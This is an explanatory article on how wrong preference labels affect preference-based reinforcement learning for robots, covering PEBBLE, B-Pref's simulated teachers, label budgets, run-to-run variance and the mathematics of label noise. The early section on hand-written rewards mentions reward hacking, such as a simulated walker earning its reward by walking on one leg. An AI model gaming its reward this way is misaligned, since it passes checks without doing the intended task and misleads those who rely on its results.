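# Wrong preference labels in preference-based reinforcement learning for robot control

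## How a robot learns from comparisons and where wrong labels enter

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a robot, real or simulated, from comparisons. A teacher watches two short clips of the robot's behaviour, called segments, and says which is better or that they are equally good. A neural network learns a numerical reward from many of these answers, called preference labels, and the robot then learns to maximize that reward. Nobody has to write the reward by hand, but it depends on the teacher's answers, some of which are wrong. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for these methods, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that two leading algorithms learned well from correct labels but often poorly when the teacher could make mistakes.

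### Policy, reward and return

A policy is the rule that maps a robot's current state, such as its joint positions and speeds, to its next action, such as a set of joint torques. The reward is a number attached to each step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. During training, later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, the usual value in these experiments, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.37. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to make the return as high as possible.

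Normally a programmer writes the reward as a formula, and the learner maximises that formula rather than what the programmer intended. In *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024) name two difficulties. One is reward hacking, where the agent collects a high reward without doing the intended task. The other is reward shaping, which means balancing rewards for reaching the goal with rewards that guide the agent towards it.

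Even specialists need several attempts to write a reward that a learner can't exploit. Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, a set of simulated control tasks, note that it is easy to write a task that a learner can solve by an unexpected "cheat". They ran a variety of learning agents on every task and revised the designs until they judged them safe from exploitation. Yet *PEBBLE* (2021) reports that the suite's two-legged Walker can earn its hand-written reward by walking on one leg. The choice of reward formula can also greatly affect how often a robot arm succeeds. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, trained the same algorithms on the same ten robot-arm tasks under two generations of hand-written rewards. One algorithm, PaCo, succeeded in an average of 26.2% of attempts with the older rewards and 73.6% with the newer ones.

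### One round of the loop

Comparisons replace the formula. In the online version of the method, collecting labels and training the robot alternate, and one round goes as follows.

1. The policy controls the robot for some thousands of steps, and the program stores every state and action in a buffer.
2. The program cuts pairs of equally long segments out of the buffer. Lee and colleagues used segments of 50 steps for walking robots and 25 for a robot arm.
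3. The teacher labels each pair. The label is (1, 0) if the first segment is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) if they are equal.
4. The program refits the reward model, the neural network that gives each state and action a score, to all the labels collected so far.
5. The policy trains on the scores from the refitted reward model, and the next round begins.

Wrong labels enter at the third step. Their effects carry into later rounds, because the policy trained in each round generates the segments for the next.

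How often the teacher answers depends on the task. In one of the settings that Lee and colleagues used for Walker, the teacher gives 100 labels every 20,000 steps, up to a limit of 1,000 labels, which makes ten sessions. In one setting for the robot arm, the teacher gives 50 labels every 5,000 steps, up to a limit of 10,000, which makes 200 sessions.

### From labels to rewards

A label says which of two segments is better but not by how much, and it says nothing about single steps. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons, bridges the gap. Write $\hat r$ for the score that the reward model gives to one step, and $\hat R_0$ and $\hat R_1$ for the total scores of segments $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^0$ is then

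$$P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{\exp(\hat R_0)}{\exp(\hat R_0) + \exp(\hat R_1)}, \qquad \hat R_i = \sum_t \hat r(s^i_t, a^i_t).$$

Training compares this prediction with the label $y = (y_0, y_1)$ through the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\big[\, y_0 \ln P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y_1 \ln P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] \,\big],$$

and changes the network's weights so as to make the average loss over all labels smaller.

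For example, suppose two segments have three steps each. The reward model gives the steps of $\sigma^0$ the scores 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, a total of 1.8, and the steps of $\sigma^1$ the scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, a total of 0.8. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^0$ is $e^{1.8}/(e^{1.8}+e^{0.8})$, or about 0.73. If the teacher does prefer $\sigma^0$, the loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the teacher prefers $\sigma^1$, the loss is $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and training will push the scores of $\sigma^1$ up and those of $\sigma^0$ down, whether the teacher's label is correct or a mistake.

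The formula depends only on the difference between the two totals. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so the labels cannot determine the reward's zero point. Small differences per step add up quickly. If the model scores one segment 0.1 higher at each of 50 steps, the totals differ by 5 and the predicted probability that this segment is preferred is above 0.99. Since one label covers the whole segment, the model has to learn from many comparisons which steps led to the preference. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty with labels of this kind.

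### PEBBLE

Most of the corrective methods in later sections modify PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm designed to need few labels. Its predecessor, which Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, trained the policy only on fresh experience, so it needed a lot of it. Lee and colleagues rebuilt that older method with a newer learning algorithm, and PEBBLE still did better in most of their environments, by a wide margin on the robot arm.

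PEBBLE starts with a period of exploration that uses no labels, because a policy with random weights produces little coherent behaviour and a teacher comparing two clips of aimless movement can convey almost nothing. For roughly the first 10,000 steps, the robot receives an artificial reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. This reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the $k$-th closest state among those it has visited. By the time the teacher sees the first pair of clips, the buffer holds a range of different movements.

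The policy learns by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains two kinds of network side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return that will follow a given state and action, and it learns by comparing each estimate with that step's reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next step. "Soft" refers to a bonus for keeping the choice of actions varied. SAC can learn from old experience as well as new, so it needs less new experience, but in this setting the old rewards were computed by an earlier version of the reward model. PEBBLE therefore recomputes the reward of every stored step each time it refits the reward model. Abdelkareem and colleagues consider the computation this relabelling requires to be PEBBLE's main limitation. Relabelling also means that a reward model spoilt by bad labels changes the rewards for all of the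 robot's stored experience, including the good steps.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each with three layers of 256 units and an output between −1 and 1. They train on the same labels from different random starting weights, so their predictions agree where the labels determine the answer and tend to differ elsewhere. The program can use those differences to choose which pairs the teacher should label. It draws a large batch at random, computes the three predicted probabilities for each pair, and sends the teacher the pairs with the highest variance. A pair with predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 (variance about 0.08) would be chosen over one with 0.72, 0.73 and 0.75 (variance about 0.0002).

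PEBBLE originally defaulted to picking the pairs whose predicted probability was closest to an even split, but later experiments often use disagreement sampling. These include the experiments in *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a method for filtering out wrong labels. On a four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found both rules better than choosing pairs at random. Both rules also led a simulated teacher to answer "equal" more often when it had that option, which means that many of the pairs the teacher sees are hard to tell apart.

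### The benchmark tasks

Nearly all of the evidence comes from two simulated test beds. The locomotion tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl). Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so returns range from 0 to 1,000. *dm_control* (2020), which describes the suite's later software, notes that a return of 1,000 is usually unattainable but that any return below 800 is certainly suboptimal.

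Walker is a two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane, with six controls. Its reward combines an upright torso, a minimum torso height and forward speed. Cheetah, also a planar biped with six controls, has to run, and its reward is simply proportional to forward speed $v$ up to 10 metres per second:

$$r(v) = \max(0, \min(v/10,\, 1)).$$

A Cheetah return of 600 thus corresponds to an average speed of about 6 metres per second. Quadruped is a four-legged robot with twelve joint torques to control. According to *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026), the Quadruped reward multiplies a term for staying upright by a term for forward speed, so a robot lying on its back gets little reward however fast it slides.

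The manipulation tasks come from Meta-world, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm. Each action consists of four numbers, three for the movement of the hand and one for the gripper, and each observation consists of 39 numbers that describe the hand, the objects and the goal. A hand-written reward between 0 and 10 measures progress at every step, and a separate yes-or-no criterion records whether the arm has completed the task. Researchers usually derive the simulated teacher's labels from the reward and score the trained policy by its success rate.

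Four of these tasks recur. In Button Press, the arm must press a button whose position changes between episodes. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives the reward as the product of a term for bringing the hand close and a term for pushing the button far enough. In Sweep Into, the arm must move a puck into a hole, and the reward encourages it to grasp the puck despite the task's name. In Hammer, the arm must pick up a hammer and drive a nail into a block. *Meta-World* (2019), the original description of the benchmark, counts a success when the nail is more than 0.09 units into the wood. Drawer Open succeeds when the drawer comes within 0.03 units of its target position. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, Hammer needs the most labels of any task, with 20,000 even at low error rates, compared with 500 for Walker.

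### What counts as a wrong label

In these experiments, a preference label is wrong when it contradicts the ground-truth reward, which is the benchmark's own formula and is hidden from the learner. If two Walker segments have ground-truth totals of 31 and 24, a label that favours the second is wrong. The error rate ε is the share of wrong labels, so a budget of 1,000 labels at ε = 0.1 contains about 100 wrong ones. Researchers can set this rate exactly because the teacher is usually a program that labels segments using the ground-truth reward and then reverses some of the labels.

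A teacher can also label two segments as a tie, written (0.5, 0.5). This label trains the reward model to predict equal total rewards for both segments, since the loss is smallest, at ln 2 or about 0.69, when the predicted totals are equal. The label is therefore useful when the segments are of similar quality. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues got better results from a teacher that labeled near-equal pairs as ties than from one that always chose the segment with the higher total, however small the difference. They also let a teacher skip a pair when neither segment shows anything worth rewarding. Skipped pairs get no label, so they can't introduce wrong ones.

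In this literature, "noise" can also mean sensor inputs that are irrelevant to the task, such as the room temperature for a robot that tidies up toys. *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem with R2N, a method that repeatedly prunes and regrows the input connections of the reward model, actor and critic until they are concentrated on the useful inputs. In the paper's experiments, up to 95% of the inputs are random numbers, and the simulated teacher answers according to the ground-truth reward. The paper treats mistaken answers as outside its scope.

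Honest disagreement between people is harder to separate from error. One person may prefer a fast gait and another a steady one, so opposite labels on the same pair can both be correct, and reversing either would fix nothing. A method can try to model this variety of preferences, but Cheng and colleagues note that one such attempt, by Xue and colleagues in 2023, needed about 100 times as many labels as their own experiments. A simulated teacher avoids the problem because one formula determines the correct label for every comparison. However, any faults in the formula then become part of the definition of correctness. When the ground-truth reward ranks a one-legged walk above a slower normal one, a person who prefers the normal walk has, by this definition, given a wrong label.

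## How oracle and mistake teachers are simulated and compared

Comparing ways to handle wrong labels takes far more labels than people can reasonably give. In the largest experiment in the paper by Cheng and colleagues, one training run on Hammer uses 80,000 labels. At five seconds per label, a person would need about 111 hours to label that run, and the experiment covers several methods with several runs each. Runs can't share labels, because the robot in each run produces its own segments. A person's true preferences also have no formula, so nobody can count that person's errors exactly.

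Lee and colleagues built B-Pref around scripted teachers, which are programs that label segments using the ground-truth reward. A scripted teacher answers immediately, and the same reward formula later scores the finished policy. Earlier papers, including the one that introduced PEBBLE, had tested their methods on scripted teachers that never made mistakes. Lee and colleagues considered this unrealistic and added five teachers that each deviate from perfect answers in a different way.

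### The teacher algorithm

One short program simulates all six teachers. It takes two segments of $H$ steps and five settings: a skip threshold, an equal threshold, a rationality constant $\beta$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and an error probability $\varepsilon$. It then runs four steps.

1. The program adds up the ground-truth reward of each segment. If even the larger total is below the skip threshold, it discards the pair and returns no label.
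2. If the two totals differ by less than the equal threshold, it returns (0.5, 0.5) and stops.
3. Otherwise it chooses one of the segments at random, using the probability given below.
4. With probability $\varepsilon$, it reverses that choice. It then returns the label.

The probability in step 3 has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, but it uses the ground-truth reward $r$ in place of the learned one:

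$$P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{\exp(\beta G_0)}{\exp(\beta G_0) + \exp(\beta G_1)}, \qquad G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the choice depends on the difference between the segments' total rewards. At $\beta = 0$, the program picks either segment with equal probability. At $\beta = 1$, it picks the better segment 73% of the time when the totals differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the probability that it picks the better segment approaches 1.

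The discount factor $\gamma$ models a person who mostly remembers the end of a segment. Unlike the discount in reinforcement learning, it gives earlier steps less weight. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the last step has a weight of 1 and the step ten places earlier has a weight of 0.35. In a 50-step segment, the last ten steps have about 65% of the total weight.

Because reversal comes last, it affects only strict preferences and never turns a tie into a wrong answer. The two thresholds use unweighted totals, so a teacher with a short memory would still judge ties on the whole segment.

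### Six teachers, one pair of segments

Each imperfect teacher changes one setting of the oracle, so that researchers can see the effect of that flaw alone. The skip and equal thresholds need extra care because reward scales differ between tasks. Lee and colleagues tie them to the robot's current performance:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}},$$

where $T$ is the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return. The threshold is thus a tenth of what the robot typically earns in one segment.

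Suppose a Walker policy has an average return of 400. With 50-step segments and 1,000-step episodes, the threshold is 2. In segment $\sigma^0$, the robot walks well and then stumbles, earning 0.60 per step for 25 steps and 0.22 per step for the next 25, a total of 20.5. In $\sigma^1$, the robot starts badly and recovers, earning 0.28 per step for 25 steps and 0.50 per step for the next 25, a total of 19.5. The correct label is (1, 0) because $\sigma^0$ has the higher total.

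| Teacher | β | γ | ε | Skip threshold | Equal threshold | Label for this pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) with probability 0.73, otherwise (0, 1) |
| Mistake | ∞ | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) with probability 0.90, otherwise (0, 1) |
| Skip | ∞ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | (1, 0) |
| Equal | ∞ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Myopic | ∞ | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) |

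Myopic gets this pair wrong every time. Its weights give $\sigma^0$ a score of about 2.4 and $\sigma^1$ about 4.8, because the stumble comes at the end of the clip. Skip keeps the pair, since 20.5 is well above 2, but would discard two segments with totals of 1.5 and 0.5. Equal's label depends on the stage of training. When the average return was 100, the threshold was 0.5, and Equal would have given the same pair a strict label of (1, 0).

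The flaws can also be combined. A teacher with $\beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would get this pair wrong about 32% of the time. (The appendix to B-Pref lists $\varepsilon = 0$ for Mistake, which would make it identical to Oracle. The main text has 0.1, the value that fits the teacher's description.)

Stoc and Mistake both give wrong labels, but Stoc rarely does so when one segment is much better than the other. If the segments' total rewards differ by 10, Stoc errs about once in 22,000 answers, while Mistake still errs once in ten. *Residual Reward Models* points out that Mistake therefore produces labels that no reward function can explain. For example, if segment A is better than B and B is better than C, Mistake answers correctly 90% of the time on every pair. To predict 90% for A over B, the reward model must place their totals about 2.2 apart, and it must do the same for B and C.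 A and C are then 4.4 apart, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts 98.8% for A over C instead of 90%. Stoc's labels have no such conflict because they come from the formula that the reward model assumes.

Mistake's error rate is the same in every task, which is a practical advantage in experiments. Stoc's error rate depends on the reward scale. Suppose that two segments differ at each step by 1% of the maximum reward. In Walker, where a step earns at most 1, the totals of two 50-step segments then differ by 0.5, and Stoc errs 38% of the time. In Meta-world, where a step earns up to 10, the totals of two 25-step segments differ by 2.5, and Stoc errs 8% of the time. Sampling rules that select more hard pairs also raise Stoc's error rate but leave Mistake's unchanged.

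### How experiments score the result

For locomotion, Lee and colleagues report the normalised return,

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the policy trained on preferences}}{\text{average return of a policy trained on the ground-truth reward}}.$$

PEBBLE is naturally compared with SAC, the algorithm that trains its policy, given the true reward at every step. If SAC reaches a return of 950 on Walker and PEBBLE reaches 760, PEBBLE's normalised return is 760/950 = 0.80. Because the same learning algorithm could do better with the true reward, a low score reflects what the robot lost by learning from labels. Manipulation tasks are scored by success rate.

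Results vary from run to run because the networks start from random weights and the robot explores at random. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and summarised the runs by the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters and averages the rest. For example, if eight runs have normalised returns of 0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, their ordinary mean is 0.69 and their interquartile mean is 0.86.

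The interquartile mean keeps one extreme run from deciding a comparison. It can also hide a real problem. In this example, two of the eight robots learned almost nothing, and the interquartile mean excludes both. If wrong labels cause occasional complete failures, the ordinary mean is more informative. Lee and colleagues give the mean and the median in their supplement.

### What B-Pref found in 2021

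Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO, their reimplementation of the 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues, on Walker, Quadruped, Button Press and Sweep Into. To keep the comparison fair, they gave both algorithms the same rule for choosing pairs and a period of unlabelled exploration, which the reference policies also had.

Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip, and often poorly with Mistake and Stoc. The damage from 10% wrong labels depends on the task, although later papers often cite this result as proof that such labels can ruin learning. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the robot trained with PEBBLE still pressed the button in 93% of attempts at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

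On Quadruped, both Skip and Equal led to better policies than Oracle. Cheng and colleagues later ran PEBBLE with the same teachers and found a similar pattern, with average returns of 620 with Oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip. A plausible reason is that Oracle gives a strict label however small the difference, which trains the reward model to separate two segments that are almost equally good.

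The evidence for this effect is fairly weak, though. Each average comes from five runs, and the gap of 156 between Skip and Oracle is only 1.7 times its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance. MRN, another method built on PEBBLE, did slightly better with Oracle (683) than with Equal (667) or Skip (653).

B-Pref also compares asking for a constant number of labels per session with asking for more at the start or more at the end, keeping the total the same. The schedule made little difference in most tasks. This test used only Oracle, so it remains open whether timing matters when some answers are wrong. In another test, on Quadruped, choosing pairs that were as different as possible from one another did no better than choosing pairs at random, and it took longer to compute.

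### How later papers use the protocol

Papers still used B-Pref's teachers in 2025 and 2026, although many now test error rates above 10%. Cheng and colleagues tested five error rates up to 30%. *Residual Reward Models* uses the Stoc teacher and a mistake teacher with error rates of 10% and 15%. *TREND* (2025), which combines preference labels with a few expert demonstrations, tests rates up to 40% on Meta-world. At 50% the labels would contain no information, so 40% is close to the limit for this kind of error.

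Other papers change the teacher itself. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) keeps the scripted oracle but makes the probability of reversing a label depend on the two segments. Its baseline is the mistake teacher, which reverses labels with a constant probability. The paper also removes ties from the training data, so its experiments have no counterpart to the Equal teacher.

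*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) simulates a group of four teachers and extends $\beta$ to negative values. Three teachers have $\beta = 1$. The fourth has either $\beta = 0$, so it answers at random, or $\beta = -1$, so it tends to prefer the worse segment. On the example pair above, a teacher with $\beta = -1$ would choose the worse segment 73% of the time. Each teacher labels its own pairs, so no method can find errors by comparing several answers about the same pair.

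*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scheme to users who rate single segments as good or bad. Each segment gets a score between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "good" if the score is above 0.5. For each label, the program picks one of the five B-Pref flaws at random and applies it. At the two strengths tested, this changed 16% and 28% of the labels.

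Their version also shows why a value of $\beta$ means little without the reward scale. The milder stochastic rule uses $\beta = 1$, as in B-Pref, but a score can be at most 0.5 above the threshold, so even a perfect segment gets the label "good" only 62% of the time. At the same $\beta$, a Walker segment that beats its rival by 5 points gets the preference label more than 99% of the time. The share of wrong labels is therefore a better basis for comparing papers than the teacher's settings.

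### Error rate and label budget

A graph of performance against error rate shows the effect of wrong labels only if the label budget stays the same. In Cheng and colleagues' main experiments, which test their filtering method RIME, the budget increases with the error rate. Walker gets 500 labels when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 and 1,000 otherwise. The budgets for Cheetah, Quadruped, Button Press and Sweep Into double at the same point. Hammer gets 20,000 labels at low error rates, 40,000 at 0.2 and 0.25, and 80,000 at 0.3.

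Cheng and colleagues also ran RIME with the smaller budget at every error rate, so the two effects can be separated. The table gives average returns for Walker and Quadruped and success rates for the other two tasks.

| Task | Smaller / larger budget | ε = 0.1, smaller | ε = 0.2, smaller | ε = 0.3, smaller | ε = 0.3, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 / 1,000 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
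| Quadruped | 2,000 / 4,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button Press | 10,000 / 20,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |
| Hammer | 20,000 / 80,000 | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% | 58.5% |

Hammer is the clearest case. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$, RIME succeeds in 1.8% of attempts with 20,000 labels and in 58.5% with 80,000. In the main results, its success rate is higher at 30% wrong labels than at 10%, because the 80,000 labels used at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ include about 56,000 correct ones, while the 20,000 used at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ include only about 18,000.

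Extra labels don't always make up for the errors. On Walker, 1,000 labels at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ include about 700 correct ones, and 500 labels at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ include about 450, yet the larger set gives a lower return (741 against 909). So wrong labels do harm beyond taking the place of correct ones.

RIME and PEBBLE get the same number of labels at any given error rate, so the changing budgets don't make the comparison between them unfair. But the budget changes make it hard to interpret the averages that Cheng and colleagues report over all five error rates, such as 838 for RIME and 692 for PEBBLE on Walker. Each average mixes two budgets, and its standard deviation mixes differences between runs with differences between error rates.

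Li and colleagues avoid the problem by using the same label budget at every error rate. With 1,000 labels on Walker, RIME's average return falls from 848 at 10% wrong labels to 633 at 20%, 363 at 30% and 120 at 40%.

### Runs, spread and replication

Many methods differ less from each other than runs of the same method do. RIME's average of 58.5% on Hammer has a standard deviation of 42 percentage points. The largest possible at that average is about 49, if every run scored either 0% or 100%. The runs must therefore be widely split, with some robots mastering the task and others hardly learning it, so the average doesn't describe a typical robot.

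With results this scattered, five or ten runs are too few to show which of two close methods is better. On Hammer at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the method closest to RIME was ADT, a simpler filtering method, which scored 37.6%. Even if both figures come from ten runs, RIME's 21-point lead is only about 1.3 times its standard error. PEBBLE scored 8.6% in the same test, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

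When results vary widely between runs, a method can also appear to do better with more wrong labels. On Sweep Into, Li and colleagues report an average return for RIME of 1,331 at 20% wrong labels and 1,718 at 30%, with the same budget. The standard deviation at 30% is 2,078, which is larger than the average. With five runs, one or two unusually high returns are enough to produce the apparent improvement.

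The shaded bands in Cheng and colleagues' graphs show the standard deviation, which describes how much single runs differ. Hosseini and colleagues show the standard error of the average. With ten runs, a standard-error band is about a third as wide as a standard-deviation band for the same data, so the evidence in two papers may be equally strong even if the bands overlap in only one of them.

Repeating an experiment in another laboratory is a harder test than adding runs. Cheng and colleagues report a return of 741 for RIME on Walker with 1,000 labels at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, while Li and colleagues report 363 for the same condition. The two papers list the same number of labels per session, the same learning rate and the same length of unlabelled exploration. If each figure comes from five runs, the gap is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The cause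 is probably a difference that the papers don't list, perhaps in the code. On Quadruped, the returns in the two papers are close, at 301 and 313.

Tasks with the same name can also differ. The earlier method RL-VLM-F gets its preference labels from an AI model that compares images. According to a footnote in *TREND*, the published RL-VLM-F results came from an environment that started the same way in every episode, while *TREND* randomises the arm's starting position and the goal. A policy can solve the fixed version by memorising one movement. Papers can also report different measures. For the Meta-world tasks, Li and colleagues report returns while Cheng and colleagues report success rates, and there is no way to convert one into the other.

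### What each method knows about the errors

A method whose settings are chosen using the true error rate has an advantage it would not have with a real teacher. ADT drops the labels that the reward model fits worst, up to a maximum share that the experimenter sets. Cheng and colleagues set that maximum to 0.3 and tested ADT at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, so the maximum matched the share of labels that were wrong. RIME used the same filtering settings at all error rates. This difference favoured ADT, which makes RIME's higher average scores somewhat more impressive.

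Knowing which teacher gave a label can also help. The method of Hosseini and colleagues uses a number that identifies the teacher behind each answer, so it can learn that one teacher is usually wrong. RIME evaluates each label separately and doesn't use that number. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME was not designed for a teacher who systematically prefers the worse segment. Their experiment can show the value of knowing who answered, but not which method filters labels better. *TREND* also uses extra information, in the form of demonstrations, and a comparison with a method that learns from labels alone has to take them into account.

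The ground-truth reward can also affect results through tuning. Lee and colleagues optimised every algorithm's settings separately for each task. Cheng and colleagues tried three values of one setting for RUNE, a competing method, and reported the best result for each task. Such tuning makes the comparison fairer to competing methods, but it requires scoring the finished policies, and in these benchmarks the scores come from the ground-truth reward or the task's success criterion. Someone training a robot from human answers, without either measure, would have to choose settings another way and might get worse results than the benchmarks suggest.

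## How a wrong label damages the reward model and the policy

The training data doesn't mark which labels are wrong, so the reward model learns from wrong labels the same way it learns from correct ones. How much a wrong label changes the reward depends first on what the model already predicts for that pair.

### The pull of a single label

Write $d = \hat R_0 - \hat R_1$ for the reward gap between two segments and $P$ for the predicted probability that the teacher prefers $\sigma^0$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $P = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, and the derivative of the cross-entropy loss is simply the prediction minus the label:

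$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d} = P - y_0.$$

Training widens the gap in favour of $\sigma^0$ when the value is negative, and narrows or reverses it when the value is positive. In the earlier example with totals of 1.8 and 0.8, the prediction was 0.73. If $\sigma^0$ really is better, a correct label gives −0.27 and a wrong one gives +0.73, which is 2.7 times as large in magnitude. If the model already predicts 0.99, the values are −0.01 and +0.99, and the wrong label's value is 99 times as large.

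*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes the same weighting in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that adjusts a language model to preference labels without a separate reward model. A label has the most weight when the model ranks the two answers in the opposite order. This is useful when the labels are correct, because training concentrates on what the model still gets wrong, but it also gives wrong labels the most weight on the pairs that the model ranks correctly and most confidently.

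A wrong label pushes equally on the score of every step in a segment, because the segment's total is the sum of those scores. If a 50-step clip of good walking is wrongly labeled as the worse of a pair, the label pushes down the scores of all 50 steps. Since one network scores every state, the scores of similar states in other clips fall too.

### What many labels converge to

Suppose now that the teacher reverses labels at rate ε, and that the model sees many pairs that look alike to it, with the better segment listed first. A share $1-\varepsilon$ of the labels pulls with $P - 1$ and a share ε pulls with $P$. The average pull is

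$$(1-\varepsilon)(P-1) + \varepsilon P = P - (1-\varepsilon),$$

which is zero when $P = 1-\varepsilon$. With 500 labels at ε = 0.1 and a prediction of 0.9 for every better segment, the 450 correct labels pull with a combined strength of 450 × 0.1 = 45, and the 50 wrong ones pull back with 50 × 0.9 = 45.

A prediction of $1-\varepsilon$ corresponds to a reward gap of $\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, the log-odds of a correct label. The table lists this gap, its per-step average over a 50-step segment, and the approximate number of labels needed relative to training with no flipped labels.

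| Error rate | Best prediction | Reward gap | Gap per step | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.044 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.028 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.017 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.008 | 25 times |

An oracle's labels set no such limit, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, until the network reaches the ends of its output range of −1 to 1. Wrong labels therefore compress the learned reward. They also hide how much better one segment is than another, because the mistake teacher is equally likely to mislabel a pair whether the difference is large or small.

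As long as ε is below one half, the gap stays positive, so with unlimited data the better segment of a pair still gets the higher total. This holds even if no reward function can match the labels, provided the teacher compares all pairs equally often. In the earlier example of segments A, B and C, where the teacher is right 90% of the time on each pair, the best-fitting model ranks the segments correctly but predicts about 84% for A over B and for B over C, and about 96% for A over C.

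An uneven choice of pairs can make the model rank segments in the wrong order. If a fourth segment, D, is better than A, B and C, but the teacher compares D almost only with C, and A almost only with B, the model scores D about 2.2 above C. It scores A about 4.4 above C, because the gaps from A to B and from B to C add up. The model therefore ranks A over D, however many labels it gets.

### Why the cost in labels grows so fast

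The last column of the table follows from a short argument. Count each correct answer as +1 and each wrong one as −1. The expected answer is then $(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 1 - 2\varepsilon$, which shrinks from 0.8 at 10% wrong labels to 0.2 at 40%. The average of $n$ answers fluctuates by chance with a standard error of up to $1/\sqrt{n}$. To keep the signal equally clear against these fluctuations, $(1-2\varepsilon)\sqrt{n}$ has to stay constant, so $n$ must grow as

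$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

The number of votes needed on a single pair grows similarly with ε. For the majority to be right 99% of the time, five votes are enough at ε = 0.1, but about 30 are needed at ε = 0.3 and about 130 at ε = 0.4.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a formal version for language models. Their bound on the policy's error is proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, so the number of labels $n$ needed to reach a given bound is proportional to $\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$. The proof assumes that the training loss corrects for a known error rate and that the dataset covers the relevant range of answers. PEBBLE makes no such correction and collects its data during training, so the formula is a rough guide for PEBBLE and probably underestimates the number of labels it needs.

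An experiment on Walker suggests how optimistic the formula is. According to the formula, training needs 16 times as many labels at ε = 0.4 as at ε = 0.1. Cheng and colleagues gave RIME 20 times as many at ε = 0.4, but its return was only 555 with 10,000 labels, compared with 909 with 500 labels at ε = 0.1. Increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 5,000 at ε = 0.4 raised the return only from 498 to 501.

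### Memorised mistakes

One reason for the shortfall is that a prediction of $1-\varepsilon$ minimizes the average loss only over many similar pairs. In these experiments each pair usually gets a single label, and the loss on that pair is smallest when the prediction matches the label, even if the label is wrong. A large network can come close to matching every label at once.

PEBBLE's reward networks are large for the number of labels they get. On Walker, where 30 inputs describe each step, each network has about 140,000 adjustable weights, or 280 per label in a budget of 500. Cheng and colleagues say the reward model on Walker trains for about 150 to 200 epochs, or passes over the labels. They also cite earlier research on other tasks in which networks learned general patterns in the data before fitting individual errors.

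The size of each label's gradient helps explain this sequence. Early in training, all labels produce gradients of similar size, so the correct majority decides the direction. Once the model predicts 0.97 for the better segments, each correct label contributes 0.03 and each wrong one 0.97, so 450 correct labels total 13.5 and 50 wrong ones total 48.5. The model can then reduce the remaining loss most easily by changing the reward only for details that set the mislabelled clips apart, such as an unusual lean of the torso.

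Disagreement sampling can also miss memorised mistakes. The three reward networks train on the same labels, so if they all memorise the same mistake, their predictions agree and the program is less likely to ask the teacher about similar clips.

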